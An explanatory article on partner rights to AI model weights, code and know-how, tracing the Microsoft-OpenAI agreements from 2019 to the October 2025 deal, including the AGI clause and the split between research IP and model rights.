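# Partner rights to model weights and intellectual property in AI lab deals

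## What a lab can hand to a partner

Most AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, need more money and computing power than they have. Large technology companies supply both in return for shares, revenue or rights in the models. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019. Anthropic offers its Claude models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google provides its Gemini models to Apple. Each arrangement has a contract, mostly secret, that sets whether the partner may run the model, change it, train other models on it or learn how the lab made it, and how long those rights last.

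The most valuable thing in these deals is a file of numbers, the model's weights. Training adjusts these weights, often many billions of them, until the model gives useful answers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes the file in lay terms as a list recording that the fifth matrix in the third layer holds 0.1, 1.2 and so on. A separate program, the inference code, runs a user's input through those matrices to produce an answer. Anyone with the weights, the inference code and enough computers can run the model without a connection to the lab.

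### From API access to know-how

The least a lab can give is access through an application programming interface, or API. The partner's software sends requests to the lab's machines, which compute the answers and send them back. A partner can build a whole product this way, but it can't run the model itself, and the product stops working when the lab closes the account. The lab also sees the partner's requests. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists this among the main advantages of API access for the model's developer, who can watch for risky behaviour and limit how fast a customer sends requests.

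Hosting moves the weights onto the partner's machines. The partner, usually a cloud company, runs the model for the lab or for its own customers. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "hosted access" for something much weaker, a person using a model through an app.) What a host can do alone depends on details that outsiders rarely learn, such as who holds the encryption keys and whose staff can log in. If the lab keeps those controls, it can shut the model down itself; otherwise it has to ask the partner. Hosting also creates a security risk. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that models in service run on rented chips in shared data centres, with the same files staying in place for millions of requests. A competitor that obtained the files could run or alter the model at almost no further cost.

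A partner that receives the inference code and a copy of the weights for its own use can run the model without the lab's help or knowledge. The lab can no longer see requests, correct the model or switch it off. It also has no technical way to recall an ordinary copy, so it depends on the partner's promise to delete it and perhaps a right to inspect. The lab is still better off than if it had published the weights on the internet, because it knows who has the copy and whom to sue. The copy also becomes outdated, so a partner that wants newer models has a reason to keep its promises about the one it has.

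Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's records or a company's support chats. The training program compares the model's answers with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, which changes the model's behaviour. Some labs sell this through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the lab does the training and keeps the altered weights. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. It also notes that a lab offering this service can filter the training data, and that customers may lose their version when the lab retires an old model.

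A partner fine-tuning its own copy faces neither limit. It can train the model to drop a safety behaviour as easily as to learn medical vocabulary, and Henderson and Lemley find no reliable technical way to prevent harmful changes once outsiders have the weights. A partner with custody already has the means to fine-tune, so permission to do so is a purely legal matter. If the permission ends, the lab can demand that the partner stop using the altered version, but it may have trouble finding out whether the partner complied.

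Distillation produces a different model. A "student" learns to imitate a "teacher", and the student can be smaller, cheaper or simply newer. In the classic method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the teacher gives each possible answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The temperature, *T*, controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. A high temperature gives more probability to the teacher's second and third choices, which contain information that the top answer alone lacks, such as that a blurry photograph of a dog looks somewhat like a wolf but not like a lorry. Training then adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's.

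A partner with the weights can read every score the model produces for any input. An API customer usually gets little more than the text, so it trains its student model on that. This cruder method can also work. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that outsiders with any access to a model can distil or "steal" it "with some ease". Many labs forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so permission to distil has value even to a partner that never receives the weights. Distillation is also hard to undo, because the student contains none of the teacher's files and the partner can keep using it after the licence ends unless the contract covers models derived from the licensed one.

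Source code can help a partner make models as well as use them. Inference and fine-tuning code let its engineers run and adapt the weights they have. With training code, data and a great deal of computing power, they can also repeat the training that produced those weights. The lab can require the partner to delete its copies of the code, but engineers who have worked with it for two years will remember much of how it works.

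The last item, know-how, exists largely in people's heads. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) lists training recipes and alignment procedures (the methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) among the things a model's owner might want to protect. A record of failed experiments could also belong on that list, since it saves a rival the expense of repeating them. A partner with this knowledge can build the next model by itself. Even if a court orders the partner not to use what it learned, its staff will still know it.

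A contract can grant a later item in this order while withholding an earlier one. For example, according to OpenAI's announcement of its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's rights to "research IP", meaning confidential development methods, end earlier than its rights to models and products.

### Owning, licensing and holding

News reports often describe a partner as "having" a model, which can mean that the partner owns the intellectual property (IP), has a licence, or has custody of the weights.

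Suppose an investor buys all rights in a bankrupt lab's model at auction. The investor owns the model and needs no licence, but it lacks custody of the weights and cannot run the model until somebody sends the files. A software company that pays to build a lab's model into its product through an API has a licence, but it owns no part of the model and holds no weights. A data centre that stores an encrypted backup for a lab has only custody. It has no permission to run the model and could not do so without the key.

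A partner with a wide licence, the files and skilled staff may not need ownership to carry on without a lab, but it may still have no say in what the lab does next. After OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would still have "all the IP rights and all the capability". Lawyers put this remark to him in court in 2026, The American Bazaar reported. In the same trial, Nadella testified that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026).

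### Exclusivity, carve-outs and time limits

A lab can grant the same rights to others under a non-exclusive licence, but not under an exclusive one. The wording of an exclusive licence determines whether the lab can still use the rights itself and what the exclusivity covers, which may include selling access to a model but not, for example, using it in research. An outsider can therefore learn little from the word "exclusive" alone. In February 2026 OpenAI published a joint statement affirming Microsoft's "exclusive license and access" to OpenAI's intellectual property. Two months later Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell access to the models, as Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported.

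A carve-out expressly excludes something from the licence. The IPKat (2026), a blog on intellectual-property law, notes that OpenAI excluded its consumer hardware products from Microsoft's rights. Carve-outs matter most for things that do not exist yet, since a licence to "all models" signed today may cover a system that neither side had imagined.

The term is how long the licence lasts. It can run until a date, an event, or whichever comes first. Termination ends the licence early, for instance after a breach or a bankruptcy. When an ordinary software licence is terminated, the customer stops using the program. Terminating a model licence is more complicated, because by then the partner may have fine-tuned versions of the model, other models distilled from it, and customers who rely on both. If the contract doesn't cover these, the parties will be arguing over them when the licence ends.

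### What the law protects

Different legal rights protect different parts of an AI model. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists copyright for code, patents for eligible systems and methods, and trade-secret law for weights, datasets and prompts.

Patents matter least in these deals. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention, and a lab whose advantage lies in an unpublished training method has little wish to publish it. Weights are not inventions, and *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, places them between patent and copyright. It is also hard to show that a rival is using a patented training method inside its own data centre. Patents may be becoming somewhat more important in Europe, where the law firm Skadden, in *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (2026), sees a broader scope for patents on AI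 tools, which may be prompting some companies to rely less on secrecy.

Trade-secret law suits weights better. It protects information that has economic value because its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it requires no government review. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists weight values among the things trade-secret law can cover. Ownership rests on lawful possession of the information, as the firm explains elsewhere, so nobody has to prove who "authored" the numbers. But a lab that gives a partner its weights without strict duties of confidence may weaken its claim that they are secret, which is one reason to expect long sections on security and access in these contracts.

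Trade secret protection works only against people who obtain the secret by improper means. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. The judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Companies still bring such suits, partly because they have few other rights to rely on, according to lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

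No court has set a firm precedent on whether copyright covers model weights, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably does not. Copyright requires a human author, and engineers choose the data and the method but not the individual numbers. It also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is roughly what weights are. The best counterargument is that copying a program's machine code infringes copyright, even though the code is an unreadable string of ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley answer that machine code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. That seems right for most models, though a court could give more credit to the choices behind the training. The functional nature of weights raises a similar obstacle in the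 European Union, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* asks whether the separate EU database right could apply instead.

Copyright may even expose the partner to lawsuits. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that some weights contain copies, in the legal sense, of works the model memorised in training. If so, a company that moves such weights onto its server makes a new copy of those works, and their owners could sue it. A partner taking custody of the weights would want the lab to promise to cover the cost of such claims.

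Because so little is settled, a lab has to rely mainly on its contract with the partner. That contract binds only those who signed it, so it gives the lab no contract claim against a stranger who later obtains the file. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that labs can enforce many of the standard terms they impose on the public, because federal copyright law can override state contract claims that try to control the same copying. As of 2025, they knew of no lab that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order. A negotiated agreement between two large companies is probably easier to enforce, since the partner promises to keep a secret and gets something it could not otherwise obtain.

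### How the terms become known

Outsiders almost never see a whole contract. The clearest statements of its terms come from joint announcements, such as the one in which Microsoft and OpenAI gave 2032 as the end date for Microsoft's rights to models and products. Both companies endorse the wording, so a term that appears there is very likely in the contract. But they choose which terms to disclose and paraphrase them, so a page-long definition may be reduced to half a sentence.

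Regulators can demand the documents themselves, as the US Federal Trade Commission did for its January 2025 staff report on AI partnerships. They usually have to protect business secrets when they publish, so their accounts are accurate but general.

Litigation reveals documents that companies never meant to release. During Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the court made public Microsoft planning documents from early 2023 with a target of $92 billion in returns on its OpenAI investment (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026). These are good evidence of what Microsoft hoped for, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to. The lawyers on each side also pick exhibits that help their case.

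A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file its important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, has 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of the exhibits blacked out. SEC rules let a company withhold information that it treats as private or confidential and that is not material to investors. Anthropic's redactions include chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits also lists share plans and leases, including one for chips, but no agreement licensing Claude to a cloud company. The filing is therefore much better evidence of who finances Anthropic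 than of who may use its weights and how.

That leaves leaks, which are common enough that companies plan for them. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* that OpenAI announced its own June 2026 filing because it expected the news to get out. Reporters who rely on unnamed sources are often the first to learn of a price or an end date. But their sources may have seen only a draft or may want one side to look good, and even a correct figure can be reported without the condition the contract attaches to it.

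## Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to mid-2025

More is public about Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI than about most such deals because Elon Musk sued both companies. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, accuses its leaders of turning a charity into a business that enriched them and Microsoft. By the trial in spring 2026, lawyers had filed emails, depositions and the 2019 contract itself. The most reliable account of the terms is Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 court order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, which summarises the agreements from largely undisputed facts. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, has the fullest account of the emails and slides, based on more than 200 of the documents, including exhibits that Musk's side selected.

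### One model for one year

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computers they needed. They set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit that capped investors' returns, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. In a confidential memo the month before, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the board that Google had pulled ahead in AI and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He wrote that gaps in "experience and talent" would make Microsoft's own programme slow and risky, according to GeekWire's reporting from the trial. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, still wanted the company to build its own AI, according to a deposition by Satya Nadella, its chief executive.

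OpenAI publicly described a loose licensing arrangement. OpenAI (2019) announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most kinds of work at least as well as people. According to Fortune (2019), Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder who wrote the announcement, said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a given technology.

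According to the judge's summary of the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and become OpenAI's only cloud supplier. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. GeekWire describes the 2019 rights more broadly, as a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, so the contract may also grant non-exclusive rights that the judge had no reason to mention.

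Microsoft's rights as an investor were stronger. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed approval from partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. These included changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution. GeekWire calculated that Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto over these decisions.

### GPT-3 and the word "exclusive"

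Developers had used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 through an API since June 2020. That September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed the model to Microsoft for Microsoft's "own products and services". VentureBeat reported that Microsoft called the licence exclusive. The judge doesn't name the one model that the 2019 contract provided for, but it was probably GPT-3, since OpenAI presented the licence as part of the partnership announced that year.

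Existing customers kept their API access, but Tech Brew (2020) reported that only Microsoft would get GPT-3's "underlying code", presumably some combination of weights and inference code. Miles Feldstein, co-founder of the email start-up OthersideAI, predicted that Microsoft would use GPT-3 to build a competitor to his product. The API already ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so the weights must have been on Microsoft's machines before the licence, which changed what Microsoft could lawfully do with them.

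Under the exclusive licence, OpenAI kept the right to commercialise its own technology, Nadella testified in May 2026 (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). English lawyers would call this a sole licence, because it excludes third parties such as Google but not the owner. At the time of the licence, Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That was an exaggeration if the licence covered only one model for one year, but Microsoft's rights soon expanded.

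### The 2021 and 2023 agreements

Microsoft made two more large investments, and each time the companies amended the collaboration agreement. The table follows the January 2026 court order.

| Agreement | Investment | Limit on Microsoft's return | Technology rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive licence to one model for one year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Wider rights to commercialise the resulting IP |
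| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | Further expansion of IP rights |

The companies didn't disclose the 2021 deal until January 2023, according to GeekWire, so for almost two years outsiders judged the partnership by outdated terms. During the talks, Altman wrote to Microsoft in February 2021 that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money".

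The order doesn't list the rights that each amendment added, but Nadella's testimony gives some of them. Piedmont Exedra reported that over the three deals, Microsoft obtained OpenAI's "know-how" as well as its licence. Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it is entitled to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. Engineers working there could pick up know-how that nobody can get from a finished model.

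Nadella saw the risk of relying on OpenAI without such rights. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he testified, according to GeekWire. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a small company, for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry.

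### How the AGI clause worked

Microsoft's rights widened, but they did not extend to AGI. OpenAI wrote on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that such a system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). This was the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Fortune reported in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on it but had not taken it, and Microsoft still had no seat when the board fired Altman in 2023.

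The 36-page 2019 contract became public as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Willison points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that this is the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles.

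Under this wording, if OpenAI's directors decided that a system met the definition, it would fall outside the licence, and Microsoft could not sell it or build products on it. The "other commercial terms" would also stop applying to that system, which could include Microsoft's exclusive right to supply the computers. The nonprofit would control the technology it considered most important, and no commercial partner would have a claim to it.

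Accounts differ on what would have happened to older models after a declaration of AGI. Willison describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology becoming "null and void", while GeekWire says Microsoft would have lost access only to future models. OpenAI's wording fits GeekWire's account better, because it limits the licence to pre-AGI technology, and a model from 2023 would still be pre-AGI technology after a later declaration. On that reading, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had, but models in this field go out of date in a year or two.

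The definition gave the directors few measurable criteria. It doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs, most tasks or most wages, or how much human supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. One person could call a model AGI because it outperformed professionals at most office tasks, while another could object that it couldn't do physical work such as repairing a roof. If the companies had gone to court, each could have found experts to support its reading.

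Microsoft and OpenAI also had opposite financial interests in whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A vote by OpenAI's directors that it had could release its most valuable product from its largest commercial commitment. The New York Times, citing a person familiar with the negotiations, reported in October 2024 that OpenAI executives saw the clause as a path to a better contract. Microsoft had spent billions expecting each new model to be better than the last, and such a vote would end its access just as the technology became most valuable. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had also agreed not to pursue AGI itself until 2030, so an early declaration might have left it without OpenAI's system or one of its own.

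OpenAI still had good reasons not to use the clause, which was probably more useful to it as a threat. A doubtful declaration would almost certainly have led to a lawsuit against Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and could veto its reorganisation.

### The reported $100 billion definition

In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, reported that the 2023 agreement used a different definition of AGI. The companies had not disclosed that agreement. According to the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion.

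The court order makes the $100 billion figure more believable, because the limits on Microsoft's returns from its three investments add up to $92 billion (20 + 12 + 60) before counting any other early investor. Microsoft projected exactly that return in its planning papers of early 2023, so the projection looks like the sum of what the contracts allowed rather than an independent forecast of OpenAI's success.

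The limits were also due to rise. At 20% a year, the $60 billion limit would reach $72 billion in January 2025 and $86.4 billion in January 2026. If the threshold in the definition of AGI rose with the limits, OpenAI would have had to reach a higher figure every year. But The Information gave only one figure, so the threshold may have been fixed.

A test based on profits would have helped Microsoft a great deal, because even OpenAI's revenue was only about $2 billion in 2023 and a little over $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse". But because of the word "ability", OpenAI could have argued that a new system was capable of earning $100 billion long before it had done so, and the companies would then have been disputing a business forecast.

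If The Information was right, OpenAI's public explanation was incomplete. In July 2024, Fortune was still quoting the statement that the board determined when OpenAI had reached AGI, without mentioning profits. The board may have kept the final decision but had to apply the profit test when making it.

### Nadella's claim in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, without consulting Microsoft, which had by then committed $13 billion to OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, told Nadella and Scott about the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it.

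During these days, Nadella told New York magazine that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. He added, "We are below them, above them, around them," The American Bazaar reported. "Below" plausibly refers to the Azure machines that ran OpenAI's models, and "above" to the Microsoft products that used them.

For existing models, the claim was probably true. If OpenAI had closed that week, Microsoft could most likely have kept GPT-4 running for its customers, because it had a licence, the models ran in its data centres, and its engineers had spent years building products with them. Microsoft also controlled much of what OpenAI needed to continue. Part of its latest investment was access to Microsoft's servers, according to Semafor's *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*.

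Building a successor to GPT-4 would have been harder, and Microsoft acted that weekend as if it needed OpenAI's people. Its lawyers had papers ready to file on Monday morning for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion. That was almost twice its total commitment to OpenAI. Microsoft was partly trying to keep the staff away from rivals, and Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to "go to our competition". The $25 billion therefore reflects more than the value of OpenAI's know-how to Microsoft, but Microsoft probably wouldn't have considered paying it if it already had "all the capability".

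Altman returned within days, and Microsoft never had to find out whether it could continue alone.

### The quarrel over o1

A smaller dispute in 2024 concerned know-how directly. That September, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, which made it much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. The Information reported in March 2025 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had complained angrily to OpenAI staff on a video call the previous autumn that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it had made o1 reason in this way. The account rests on an unnamed source, and no relevant document from the trial has come to light.

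Microsoft offered o1 to its own cloud customers but still needed an explanation of how OpenAI had trained it. With the weights and inference code, engineers can only give o1 a problem and read the steps it writes out. They can't tell which problems OpenAI trained it on, how the training rewarded good chains of steps over bad ones, or which earlier attempts failed. Distilling o1, if the licence allowed it, might have given Microsoft a model nearly as good, but to build a better one, its engineers would want the training method.

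Microsoft had at least an argument under the contract, since Nadella testified that know-how was among the things it received, but a breach would have been hard to show. If OpenAI had failed to deliver a file of weights, Microsoft could have proved it easily. Documentation can be late, or accurate but too thin to be useful, and OpenAI could answer that it had supplied what the contract required. Microsoft's right to embed staff should have helped, because embedded engineers don't have to wait for documents. Either Microsoft made little use of that right or its people were not close enough to the work on o1.

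### What each side wanted changed in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025, and the change needed Microsoft's approval under rights it had held since 2019. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request, GeekWire reported. Because OpenAI had a deadline, Microsoft could wait for terms it liked without rejecting this request.

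Besides approval, OpenAI wanted more freedom to choose its suppliers and customers. Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work, and OpenAI's demand for computing power was growing too fast for one supplier to meet comfortably. OpenAI also wanted to limit what Microsoft received automatically. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the companies disagreed over Windsurf, a coding start-up OpenAI had agreed to buy, because OpenAI did not want Microsoft, which sells a competing product, to get Windsurf's technology.

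Microsoft wanted access that OpenAI's directors could not vote to end, and a large share of the restructured company. The size of that share depended on OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated it at $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, at $353 billion, according to court filings that GeekWire read. If Microsoft's existing rights to profits were worth $50 billion, for example, it could claim 28% to 41% of the company on Morgan Stanley's figures, but only 14% on Goldman's.

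The AGI clause was harder to settle with money. OpenAI had said publicly since 2019 that its licences would stop at AGI, and the clause was one of the few commercial terms that put its nonprofit mission ahead of its largest investor's interests. As the models improved, Microsoft had less and less reason to accept it. The companies signed a nonbinding memorandum in September 2025. Their full agreement in October required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI.

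## The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an agreement that settled most of that year's disputes. Microsoft let OpenAI turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay profits to shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. In return, Microsoft got new technology rights and about 27% of the restructured company. The companies valued that stake at roughly $135 billion, which implies that all of OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Goldman Sachs had estimated $353 billion on OpenAI's behalf.

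The best evidence of the contract's terms is a list of eleven changes that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft published in almost identical words. Microsoft (2025) filed the text with the SEC the next day, which makes the list more trustworthy because a company risks penalties if it misleads investors in such a filing.

### Models and products through 2032

Nine months earlier, Microsoft (2025) described a contract that ran through 2030 and gave it rights to OpenAI's IP, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for products such as its Copilot assistant. The new agreement extends Microsoft's IP rights for models and products through 2032.

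The clause that adds two years to Microsoft's licence also extends it to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", and this second change probably matters more. Under the old AGI clause, the licence excluded any system that OpenAI's board declared to be AGI. Now, if OpenAI releases a system in 2030 and an expert panel agrees that it is AGI, Microsoft can still build it into Copilot. Jason Ader, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, told clients that the 2032 date "protects the foundation" of Microsoft's Copilot strategy and its sales of OpenAI models through Azure, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025).

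Microsoft can train these models further as well as run them. In *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella said Microsoft would use OpenAI's models "to the maximum" in its products for the next seven years. He said it would also fine-tune them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and do some "mid-training", a larger round of extra training, on data that only Microsoft has. That work requires the weights, or at least a great deal of control over them.

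Patel also suggested that Microsoft had the right, in theory, to distil OpenAI's models or to "fork" its code, meaning to copy the entire repository and develop the copy separately. Nadella answered that he didn't want to spend computing power on duplicating what OpenAI had already made. That would be an odd reply if the contract forbade distilling or forking, but he neither confirmed nor denied that Microsoft had the right.

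### What counts as research IP

Microsoft's rights to "research IP" end sooner, when the expert panel verifies AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first. The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" and gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example.

They then said that research IP does not include model architecture (the design of the network), model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, or any IP related to data-centre hardware and software. They added that "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights".

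The exclusions only remove items, including the model weights, from the category of rights that expires by 2030. Microsoft therefore keeps its rights to the weights until 2032. The list is easy to misread because exclusions in a licence usually name things the licensee can't have.

Several press summaries got this wrong or left out the part that makes it clear. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reported in Fortune that Microsoft would not get the weights or core architectural details of any models considered "research". The companies announced no such restriction, and they included research-only models in what Microsoft has rights to. heise online's *Microsoft and OpenAI agree on new partnership rules* correctly listed weights, architecture and code as outside the research rights, but omitted that Microsoft keeps them, so readers could easily conclude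 that Microsoft had lost the models themselves. Lockwood, who summarised the deal on a personal website, found the wording unclear and asked whether Microsoft has both kinds of IP on different terms. It does, as The Decoder reported.

One ambiguity remains, over the weights of models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The list of exclusions from research IP begins with "Beyond that" and comes immediately after the example of internal models. The most natural reading is that an internal model is research IP in its entirety, weights included, and that the exclusions apply to all other models. Microsoft would then lose its rights to internal models when the panel verifies AGI, or at the end of 2030. If weights were never research IP, Microsoft would keep its rights to the weights of internal models through 2032, but then the companies would have had little reason to mention internal models.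 On both readings, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's internal models when it signed.

Training code and training data are not among the exclusions. They probably count as confidential methods, at least where they reveal how OpenAI builds a model. So in 2031 Microsoft could run and fine-tune the newest model OpenAI sells, but OpenAI would no longer have to explain how it trained that model. Microsoft reportedly wanted this kind of documentation in the 2024 quarrel over o1. The October text confirms that Microsoft has a right to confidential methods for now, but doesn't specify how much OpenAI must document.

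### Why internal models matter

The public often can't use a lab's strongest model. The lab needs time to test a new model before selling it, and it may hold one back for longer because the model costs too much to run or could help people do serious harm. It may also decide that a model is worth more to its own researchers than to customers.

OpenAI has announced a goal that could produce such a model. In the livestream on the day of the agreement, Altman said that OpenAI intended to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Field, 2025, *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, The Verge). Such a system would speed up OpenAI's work on its next models, and selling it would give competitors the same help. Field points out that Microsoft's research rights cover even models meant solely for OpenAI's internal use. While those rights last, OpenAI can't keep an automated researcher from Microsoft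 merely by not releasing it.

Once Microsoft's research rights end, OpenAI can probably withhold its best models. Suppose the panel verifies AGI in 2028, and a year later OpenAI has one model for customers and a much better one for its own staff. Microsoft would have a right only to the customer model. If OpenAI distilled the better model into a product, Microsoft would get the product but not the better model itself. OpenAI could therefore decide how much of its best technology Microsoft received by deciding what to release.

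The definition also depends on what a model is "intended" for, and OpenAI decides this and may change it. A model that starts as an experiment and later goes on sale presumably moves into the category that lasts through 2032. A model's category could determine whether Microsoft must give it up, and companies usually try to settle such questions in the full contract.

### Consumer devices and data-centre chips

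Microsoft's rights now exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware. Field connects the exclusion to the device that OpenAI is developing with Jony Ive, the former head of design at Apple. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would buy io, a start-up Ive founded, in a deal worth about $6.5 billion, and the two planned a new family of devices built around AI. At the time, OpenAI was already trying to keep the technology of the coding start-up Windsurf away from Microsoft. io's designs raised a similar problem because Microsoft sells its own computers and game consoles.

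The published exclusion covers only hardware. A model that answers questions on the device is still an OpenAI model, so Microsoft can presumably use it elsewhere. Software written specially for the device, such as its operating system or the code that determines when it speaks, is harder to classify. OpenAI would call it part of the hardware, while Microsoft might call it a product covered by its rights.

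By contrast, Microsoft retains IP rights to the hardware inside data centres. This includes AI chips and networking equipment, and OpenAI is designing its own with the chip company Broadcom, according to Investing.com's *Microsoft to leverage OpenAI's chip designs for its own semiconductor efforts* (2025). In the November interview, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, asked Nadella how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip programme. "All of it," Nadella replied. Asked whether consumer hardware was the only IP that Microsoft did not get, he said, "That's it."

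Nadella said Microsoft had given OpenAI some of Microsoft's own IP to get started, because the two had built supercomputers together. Microsoft would first build OpenAI's designs for OpenAI to use, then extend them for itself. Microsoft has good reason to want the designs. Dylan Patel estimated that Google would make 5 to 7 million of its own AI chips and Amazon 3 to 5 million, while Microsoft had ordered far fewer. A company without its own chips has to buy them, mostly from Nvidia. Dwarkesh Patel put equipment at 75% of the cost of a data centre and Nvidia's margin at 75%. If both figures are right and all the equipment comes from Nvidia, its margin is about 56% of the data centre's cost.

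It isn't clear how long Microsoft's access to the chip designs lasts. investingLive (2025) gave 2030 as the end date, but Nadella gave no date when he discussed the chips with Dylan Patel. investingLive may have confused the chip designs with research IP, which doesn't include data-centre hardware. The date could also be correct, because in January 2025 Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's infrastructure ran through 2030. The October agreement extended its rights to "models and products" through 2032, but a chip design that OpenAI uses in its own data centres isn't clearly a model or a product. Microsoft's access may also be partial, because OpenAI can license only what it owns and Broadcom may own parts of the designs.

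### What ends when a panel verifies AGI

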